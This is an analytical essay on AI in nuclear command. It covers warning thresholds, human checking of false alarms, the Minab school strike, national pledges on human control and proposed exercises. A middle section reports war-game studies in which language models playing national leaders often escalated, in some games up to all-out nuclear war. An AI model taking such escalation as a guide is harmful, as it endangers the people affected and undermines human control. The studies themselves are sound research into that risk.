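| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

An engineer who sets a display threshold at 10% to reduce clutter has in effect decided that missing a nuclear attack is only nine times as bad as a false report, and few presidents would agree. The formula is therefore most useful in reverse, to check a proposed threshold.

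A more serious difficulty is that the harm from a false report depends on who receives it. If a false report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the recipient to launch by mistake, and a mistaken launch does 10,000 units of harm on the same scale, the average harm from a false report rises from 1 unit to 11. The threshold for reporting then rises from 0.5% to about 5%. Officers should therefore pass fewer doubtful warnings to a leader who is quick to fire, which is an uncomfortable rule to apply to their own commander in chief. It would be better to make the leader less likely to fire on weak evidence, by grading warnings honestly and always offering the option to wait.

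False reports also do more harm as they accumulate. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". If officers had woken the president for each of the 78 possible-threat conferences in 1979, he would soon have stopped taking the calls seriously. To avoid this, the White House had its switchboard alert Odom first, at a level of warning that he said occurred two or three times a year. An aide can listen to a doubtful warning with little disruption and alert the president if it becomes more serious. This arrangement needs a separate threshold for each step up and someone awake at every step.

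### Whether disobedience has prevented war

According to RTVI, Orlando argues that human imperfections such as doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable, and that people have prevented disaster by following common sense instead of their instructions. He thinks AI is bad at handling new situations and recognizing its own mistakes. He would let it analyse data but not decide whether to launch.

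The cases are clearer evidence for human checking than for disobedience. In 1960, as Orlando himself recounts, the radar station in Greenland traced its signals to the moon before NORAD had informed the president. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers compared the displays with the sensors, as procedure required. Of the alarms described here, only those of October 1979 and September 1983 involved someone departing from procedure. Some analysts doubt that the American alarms came close to causing a war. Peter Huessy, a defence consultant, argues this in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*.

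Judging officers by how these alarms turned out can also be misleading. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so everyone who dismissed a warning of such an attack was right. An officer who ignored every warning would have been right as often as Petrov. These cases show that people can recognize false alarms, but not how often they would dismiss a real one. People have dismissed real warnings in conventional war. On 7 December 1941, an American officer in Hawaii told radar operators not to worry about a large group of aircraft, which he took for US bombers. They were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor.

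Human errors also do not necessarily cancel out. The political scientist Rose McDermott explains in *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that most people share certain biases most of the time, so their mistakes tend to follow patterns. If every officer on a conference call has come to expect false alarms after years of them, consulting more officers adds little protection. In a crisis, officers might instead share a bias toward believing an alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work summarized by the National Security Archive, that officers could have been jumpier in 1979 and 1980 if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false alarms, or if tensions with Moscow had been worse.

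Orlando's own argument also implies a drawback to human hesitation. He accepts that states may automate their arsenals despite the danger, and suggests that attackers would then be more cautious because they might face retaliation from a system without conscience or hesitation. If so, the hesitation he values in officers like Petrov helps protect a country from its own mistakes but also slightly weakens deterrence.

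The case for hesitation is still strong for firing, since a mistaken launch may do far more harm than a delayed one. It is weaker for reporting, because staying silent can do far more harm than making a needless call. Officers need a way to act on their doubts without hiding the warning. NORAD's confidence grades let it do this on 6 June 1980, when it reported "no confidence" in displays of some 2,000 missiles. Under a similar rule, Petrov could have fully obeyed his orders by reporting five missiles and no confidence in the warning.

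## Acting on an AI recommendation

A successor or delegate who receives a machine's recommendation may have only minutes to decide whether to follow it. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, a vice president who had just become president would have about 14 minutes between seeing a ranking of options and the deadline for launching from the silos, and might know little about the strike plans.

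Researchers have tested parts of this situation separately. Some experiments put people under the pressure of a simulated missile warning without AI advice, others gave people AI advice on less dangerous questions, and others used language models in the role of leaders.

### Playing the president in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the player in the president's place during a nuclear crisis. They ran it with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They wanted to learn which retaliatory options people consider valid, and what information and advice affect their choice.

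In *15 minutes to save the world*, a press account reposted by the International Society for Presence Research, Kütt said that the great majority of participants in the simulation so far had chosen one of the three options offered. Most picked "an escalatory option", and "only very few decided not to respond". The reporter, playing the president, was also advised to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he died. Delegation isn't legally necessary if the president dies, but it could matter if the president is alive and cannot be reached.

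Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. According to a summary by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a US president facing an incoming strike would meet even the basic expectations of rational decision-making. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of the sessions and of interviews held afterwards, so other researchers can check how participants explained their choices.

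The participants knew that nobody would die, and none of them had a president's experience or responsibility. The menu may also have influenced them, because someone given three prepared options and a few minutes to decide may feel that the task is to pick one.

Many people accept nuclear use even without the time pressure of an incoming attack. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, respondents considered using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. In both cases, about 59% said they would support a president who decided to strike.

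The results do not clearly favour keeping AI out of the decision. If people often choose to strike without AI advice, software that presented good reasons for waiting might improve their decisions. That would depend on how people treat advice from a machine.

### When people follow a machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, weakens a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a machine that is right. One group of researchers predicted that people who knew almost nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall somewhere between. Responses to national-security scenarios from 9,000 people in nine countries broadly fitted this prediction. A politician who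 has used a chatbot and sat through one briefing may therefore be more likely to defer to AI than one who has done neither. But a survey cannot show how a successor would behave during an attack, and training might change the pattern.

People can give an AI's advice too little weight and still let it replace some of their own checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave people AI predictions to help them check facts online. The participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement, but they also put less effort into checking for themselves when the AI was confident.

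In a command center, that loss of effort could be the more dangerous error. Officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they checked the sensor data. If a confident assessment had persuaded them not to check, they would have had no evidence to support their scepticism.

For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues found it best to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and to give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. That would be a bad rule for nuclear launches. The Greenland radar system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty when it had detected the moon, so a person needs to review the confident cases too. A mistaken launch also can't be corrected the next day, as a wrong fact-check can.

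### Language models as national leaders

If a decision-support system used a language model to draft or rank options, its advice would depend partly on how that model responds to a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

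*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer language models. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

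On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

The table counts both sides when a model played itself, so each model has 14 appearances.

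| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but models probably fired nuclear weapons in fewer games than that. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still count as having crossed the tactical threshold.

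Simulated accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one of these games and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all eight appearances with a deadline and in one of the six without. A model could therefore look cautious in ordinary testing and behave very differently in a crisis with only minutes to decide.

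But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. They included an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, so nothing in the game made the models think faster.

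### How the rules rewarded escalation

Under the game's scoring, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to attack cities counted for much less until one side had crossed the tactical threshold. The models did not receive the numbers behind each action, but they did receive the outcome of every earlier turn, so they could learn that the more extreme action gained territory.

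The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini made its deliberate choice of all-out war in that scenario, by the fourth turn. In another scenario, where the leader's government faced destruction, the prompt stated that "all options must be considered".

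No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, a result Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scenarios help explain this, because every one warned that losing or backing down would be disastrous and none offered anything in return for a compromise. A human player who wanted to win might have avoided concessions too.

Payne answers this kind of criticism by arguing that the prompts can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. That is a good reason to think the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave under rules that rewarded restraint.

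### A larger test with less nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked separate multiple-choice questions, so their study is a useful comparison with Payne's games but not a replication of them. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and some of the wording, and put every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

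In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

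Part of the gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% arises because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. Payne's scoring, prompts and way of counting threats may account for much of the rest.

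A successor would probably ask for a ranking once or twice, so the rate per answer is more relevant. Even 1.9% would be high if the model was responding to a false alarm, but in most of these scenarios it had to recommend what a state should do in a crisis, not whether to believe a warning.

The models' inconsistency may matter more than the rates. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Some of this inconsistency comes from the method, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers. Engineers could reduce the randomness in a fielded system so that it gives the same answer more often, but that would not make the answer better, and it could hide how close the model had been to recommending something else.

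Suppose a model recommends waiting when the president asks at minute 7, and a limited strike when the vice president asks at minute 13. The vice president would assume the evidence had become more alarming, but the model might have given either answer to the same evidence. Staff could run the model several times and report, for example, that it recommended waiting in three of five runs. A leader would then know the advice was unstable, but would have little idea what to do with it in the time left.

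Small changes to the question also altered the answers. Adding two sentences, one saying the state's survival was in danger and one mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the rate of nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models. In seven of the eight, the rate was highest when the model was advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be strategically appropriate. The effect of wording is harder to defend, because a frightened officer who typed "our survival is at stake" into a summary could change the ranking without adding any facts about the attack.

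### From a war game to a real system

None of these tests used software built for nuclear command. A military system might combine a language model with fixed rules and approved strike plans, or use no language model, and its developers could train it to be cautious. It would also advise a leader, whereas Payne told his models to act as leaders in a contest they could win. The same model might respond differently as an adviser than as a leader.

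These simulations had no human participants either, so they cannot show whether a vice president would accept a bad recommendation or whether a general on the line would object. They also cannot provide a failure rate for a real attack. In Payne's study, one appearance more or less would change a model's rate by seven percentage points.

War games are better at finding a weakness than at showing that a system is safe. If a model becomes much more aggressive when a prompt mentions a deadline, its developers have a specific problem to investigate, but a model that does not escalate in 21 simulated crises may still fail in a situation the games did not include.

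### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using an AI system under severe time pressure when the strike happened. The strike was not nuclear, but it is a case of trained staff relying on software during fast-moving operations.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

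The targeting data was wrong long before the war. The school had once been part of a military base, but Just Security writes that it was physically separated between 2013 and 2016, with its own entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the school as part of the base, and officers reportedly prepared the strike without checking whether the label was current. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In July 2026, three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

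The claims about AI come mostly from a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

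Speed left less time to catch the mistake in the Minab school strike. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped reduce work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm reviewed the school site.

Several news organizations have separately reported that the target data was out of date. As early as March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the initial inquiry pointed to a US strike. There is less evidence about AI's role, and many later articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so their agreement adds little. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes,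 2026) states that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school as a target. The New Indian Express, however, stresses that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to hit.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its report on the Iran school strike. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

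If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff assumed the software had made a check that its manufacturer says it was not meant to make, so the person with the final say gave approval based on a check nobody had made. This is slightly different from accepting a machine's answer against the evidence.

The same thing could happen with nuclear strike options. Lawyers review the prepared plans months in advance, and a target may change in the meantime. A successor who sees an option at the top of an AI ranking might reasonably assume that the software has confirmed the target is still a military one. Each recommendation should therefore state what the software did not check, in a note that takes seconds to read out, such as "target data last reviewed in March".

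### Whether AI should advise on nuclear use

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this does not settle whether AI should advise those humans. A state could keep that promise while banning AI advice altogether, allowing it only when there is no time pressure, or allowing it at any time as long as a person approves the result.

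A ban on AI launch recommendations would still let AI help detect missiles and report the condition of US forces, but no model could propose or rank uses of nuclear weapons. The main argument for a ban is that a successor with ten minutes to decide might defer to a recommendation without being able to test whether it depends on one alarming sentence in the prompt.

A ban on AI recommendations would be difficult to define. A report that the silos will be destroyed in nine minutes contains no recommendation, but many leaders would take it as a reason to fire. Planners might use ordinary AI tools to draft options and present them as their own. A ban would also deny help to a successor who had lost contact with most of the human advisers, and Weiner and Kütt's results show that people can decide badly without AI.

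Responsibility is clearest if AI use is banned. The person who ordered the launch would be responsible for the order, the advisers for what they told that person, and the planners for the options they prepared. Staff who secretly used AI would be responsible for breaking the ban.

A rule allowing AI advice only when there is no time pressure would let planners use models months before any attack to look for consequences they had missed or explore how an adversary might respond. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the answers, varying the countries involved and checking whether the options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. Planners could run these checks in a week, but a duty officer would not have time for them between a radar report and a launch deadline.

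This approach needs a clear cut-off, because a crisis can build over days and people may disagree about when the pressure began. The software could stop ranking strikes as soon as officers convened a missile attack conference. Plans prepared earlier would still reflect its influence, and a successor might mistake them for purely human work. The plans could also go out of date, as the Minab target data had. Every option that AI helped prepare should therefore be labelled as such and given an expiry date.

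The planners who used the model would have to answer for how they tested it. The commander who approved the plans would have to answer for including them in the book, and the successor for choosing one of them. The planners and the commander could not blame a lack of time, since all the AI work would have happened well before the crisis.

Allowing AI advice at any moment, with human approval, is most appealing when a successor is alone and confused. Good software might show the successor that the submarines can respond later, or that one option would hit a country that had not attacked. General Cotton's hope of giving a president options in minutes instead of hours also depends on using such tools during a crisis.

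Requiring a human to approve an AI recommendation may protect much less than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 false alarms reach successors, who without AI would launch by mistake in 2 cases. With AI, they get software that correctly recommends waiting in 990 cases and wrongly recommends launching in the other 10. If they always accept advice to wait and reject half of the bad advice to launch, they launch by mistake in 5 cases. Mistaken launches have more than doubled, even though the software is right 99% of the time and people catch half of its errors. The successors would have to reject more than 80% of the bad recommendations for the software to reduce mistaken launches.

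The result reverses if people do worse without AI. If successors alone would launch in 20 of the 1,000 cases, the same software would reduce that to 5. Supporters and opponents of AI advice therefore disagree partly about how often successors would launch without it, which nobody has measured. An experiment like The Nuclear Biscuit could help estimate this by giving some players bad AI advice, some good advice and some none, although people might behave differently in a real attack.

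Responsibility is also weakest under this arrangement. The successor who approved the recommendation would formally answer for it, despite having had the least time and knowledge of anyone involved. Others would have supplied the data, trained the model, set its aims and written the prompt, and after a disaster each could point to someone else, much as Palantir has pointed to the data it was given. A state that chose this arrangement should name in advance one official who answers for the model's performance and another who answers for the data.

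One compromise would let software recommend waiting during an attack but never firing. Mistaken advice to wait is usually easier to survive than mistaken advice to fire, at least for a country with submarines at sea. But a successor who knew the rule might take the lack of a recommendation to wait as approval to launch. To prevent this, the software would have to recommend waiting every time, and leaders might then learn to ignore it.

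On present evidence, the best of these arrangements for a state whose forces can survive an attack is to let AI help with planning but not rank strikes once missiles are reported. The state then uses the models when people can test them, and gives up only speed that it rarely needs. A state that could lose all its weapons in a first strike has a stronger reason to want advice during the attack, but it also has no evidence that the advice would be good enough.

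A commander with predelegated launch authority needs stricter limits than a successor such as a vice president. Congress and the courts can question a vice president who launches on bad advice, if those institutions survive, but a commander may act when no government is left to demand an explanation. The leader who signs the advance orders would therefore have to decide beforehand whether the commander may consult AI at all, and answer for that decision while a government still exists to review it.

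## The rules on human control, and how to test whether it is real

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes their statements, which range from one sentence by an Indian official to an act of Congress. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information and advice behind it.

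A promise that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to keep, because it doesn't limit what software does beforehand. A state could let software detect an attack, grade the warning, rank the responses and put one of them on a screen, and still say truthfully that a person decided.

### What the United States has promised

The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to missile warning and any software that ranks options. Including decisions to stop matters because a president who regains contact may need to halt a strike that someone else began.

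Congress used narrower wording in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which says that AI should preserve the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This clause calls for human action when the forces carry out an order, but not when software assesses a warning. It also states a policy but includes no test for compliance. The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no later law on the subject.

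In May 2026 the Trump administration promised, in a report to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The factsheet treats this as the same policy, but the new wording drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the 2022 text. The 2022 text required a person in the loop for each critical action, whereas one analyst who reads the final summary might be enough to satisfy the 2026 text. But the new wording could instead be stricter, since it no longer limits the promise to actions that somebody considers critical.

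Neither version explains what it means to be in the loop of a warning system. The Defense Department's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorize each target, but a warning system has no targets to authorize. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 200 components in US nuclear command, control and communications, and someone would have to decide which ones perform actions critical to informing the president. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that no state had fully spelled out which actions must stay in human hands.

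That choice already matters in practice. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command said AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball. Scharre and Depp, however, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Both statements can be true if Strategic Command mainly uses AI on general intelligence. But general intelligence also informs a president in a crisis, so the promise should apply to it too.

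Kimball warns that using AI to work faster could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. Planners may finish a strike option months before any president sees it, and it is unclear whether their work counts as "informing" the eventual decision.

### What the other nuclear states have promised

In a working paper of August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Blueprint for Action, agreed at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, uses the same wording, and the three countries and Pakistan endorsed it. No other promise shared by several nuclear-armed states covers warning and advice as fully.

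Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on much less in November 2024. They affirmed the need for human control over the *decision* to use nuclear weapons but did not address the steps leading up to it. Scharre and Depp still consider the statement a valuable first step because China had publicly accepted the principle.

China's white paper on arms control, published a year later, calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. These are separate requirements, because a state can punish an officer for approving a recommendation he had no time to understand, even if he didn't control what happened.

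Two governments can also agree to the same wording but have different equipment in mind. According to Su and colleagues, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" in China refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The American term also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and decision-making. A joint promise about "nuclear command systems" might therefore cover early-warning satellites in one country but not in the other.

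Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This description could fit Perimeter, whose duty officers reportedly make the final decision. In December 2024 Russia had opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That objection is reasonable, but "a decisive role" is no clearer than the phrase Russia opposed.

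Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times". The word "political" seems to require a politician. A letter of last resort that leaves the decision to a submarine commander may not meet that requirement, though a government could reply that the prime minister made a political choice by writing the letter.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The second statement is narrower, because the first could also cover decisions to raise alert levels or move weapons. Pakistan has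 said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By endorsing the Blueprint, it also accepted human control over what informs those decisions.

Su and colleagues found no clear official position on the subject from Israel or North Korea in October 2025.

### The United Nations resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they put those policies into practice, as far as national security allows.

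The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had earlier approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

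Britain, France and the United States voted against a resolution that cites their own promises on human control with approval. Their votes do not prove that they reject human control, because the resolution also describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use and calls for governments to publish doctrine that they may prefer to keep secret. Still, a state that already had a detailed policy on human control could have published it without voting for the resolution.

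General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the main practical effect was to put the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that began in autumn 2026. The News India Times account of the First Committee's debate and Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mention no follow-up resolution on AI, but neither is meant to list every vote.

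Other forums have produced little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so the national reports never became a common commitment. In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and specifically mentioned early-warning systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

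In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a new dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue will cover nuclear command.

### Which human, and when the leader is missing

The table compares the texts on two points: whether they cover the information and advice behind a decision, and whose control they require.

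| Text | What stays in human hands | Does it cover information and advice? | Whose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and carrying out decisions | Yes | The president decides; the human in the loop could be anyone |
| US, British and French paper, 2022, and Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Critical actions in informing and carrying out "sovereign decisions" | Yes | Not stated |
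| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out decisions | Not in the clause on human action | The president decides; anyone could carry out the order |
| US treaty report, 2026 | Informing and carrying out decisions | Yes | The president decides; the human in the loop could be anyone |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Not stated |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear | Top military and political leaders oversee it |
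| China, 2025 | Ultimate responsibility and control of relevant weapons | Unclear | Not stated |
| Britain, 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | Unclear | Politicians, by implication |
| India, 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Unclear in February; no in October | Not stated |
| Pakistan's own statement | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | Not stated |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Yes | Not stated |

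None of the passages compared here mentions a successor, a delegate or an AI assessment that gives someone launch authority. Most of them can still apply to a lawful successor. An American vice president who takes over has the president's powers, and "sovereign decisions" can cover whoever lawfully leads the country. But officers would also satisfy a promise of control by "humans" if they obeyed the wrong person, such as a secretary of state who mistakenly believed he was in charge.

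A harder case is a commander whose advance orders permit a launch when AI certifies a nuclear strike. A human makes the final choice, so the arrangement complies with the Biden–Xi statement and India's position. It also complies with section 1638's call for human action, since people would still carry out the launch.

Whether it complies with the Nuclear Posture Review depends on which decision counts as the president's. The president decided by signing the orders, perhaps years earlier, without input from the software. The software informs the commander, whom the text does not mention. On this strict reading, nobody needs to check the AI's certification.

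On a broader reading, the launch carries out the president's earlier decision. Certifying the strike is then a critical action in executing that decision, so a person must be in the loop. This reading fits the purpose of the promise better, but an administration that wanted to automate the certification could choose the strict one.

The UN resolution comes closest to forbidding an AI trigger. Software that gives a commander launch authority has arguably "initiated" a decision on nuclear use, even though the commander makes that decision. A government could answer that the president initiated the decision by signing the orders.

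A law or policy could settle the matter by stating clearly that only the leader, a lawful successor or a named delegate may order nuclear use, and that no software output may by itself satisfy a condition that gives anyone this authority. It should apply the same rules on information and advice to whoever holds the authority at the time. These rules would not reveal who the delegates are or whether there are any.

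### Published proposals for assessing the risk

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments would then need a way to test whether those safeguards work, because better wording would not show whether people can exercise control in practice.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is the most practical of those compared here. Under it, several US defence and nuclear agencies would write a common framework for assessing AI, and the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. They would measure how often a model produces made-up information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would also watch operators use the software when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the system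 to see how the software and its users respond.

Testing operators along with the software is a strength, since a model that performs well alone may still lead tired people to stop checking its output. The weakness is in who runs the tests, because Strategic Command knows the work best but also wants the tools and would have to report its own failures. The proposal would add the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the US arsenal. This would bring in expertise but would not create an independent inspector.

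Su and colleagues focus on agreements between states. They suggest that nuclear powers identify features of AI systems that they all find destabilizing, then support general principles with safety standards, reliability tests and oversight bodies. This could reassure rivals in a way that a purely national test cannot, but it is less helpful to an official who must soon decide whether a particular program is fit for use.

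Debates on conventional autonomous weapons offer a more concrete measure. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report that says operators should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to use their judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. A tester could check whether a duty officer would meet each of these conditions in the minutes available. The list doesn't fully apply to nuclear weapons, because nobody can interrupt a nuclear missile after launch.

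None of these proposals sets out an exercise in which the leader goes missing.

### Testing with the leader missing

The tests proposed here would fill that gap, but they do not describe any government's practice. They should use a separate copy of the warning software, because simulated data in a live computer caused the false alarm of November 1979.

In the basic exercise, officers receive a simulated warning and the person playing the president stops answering. The officers do not know whether the president is dead, unconscious, cut off or slow to respond. Controllers run all four versions and release evidence gradually, including a false report of the president's death. In some runs, the vice president is unreachable too. Likely successors should take part themselves, because a trained stand-in would hide their lack of practice.

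Controllers can then make the AI output contradictory. In one run, the software reports thirty missiles with high confidence while the raw satellite data shows none. In another, two programs give conflicting readings of the same radar track, or one program ranks waiting as the best option and later ranks a strike as the best, although nothing has changed. In some runs, the scenario must include a real attack, or officers would learn that rejecting the software is always right.

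Exercises should restore contact with the president at an awkward moment, such as after a successor has given an order or a delegate has sent bombers. Officers need to practise both an ordinary outage, after which the president resumes command, and a formal transfer of power under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, after which the vice president keeps it. In one exercise, the caller who claims to be the president should be an impostor.

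To test for a suppressed alert, controllers simulate a raid in which each signal falls just below the software's display threshold. The duty officer sees an empty screen unless the system also shows how many signals it has hidden. Because the officer knows this is an exercise and will probably watch more closely than on a routine shift, a good result overstates how well the system would work in service.

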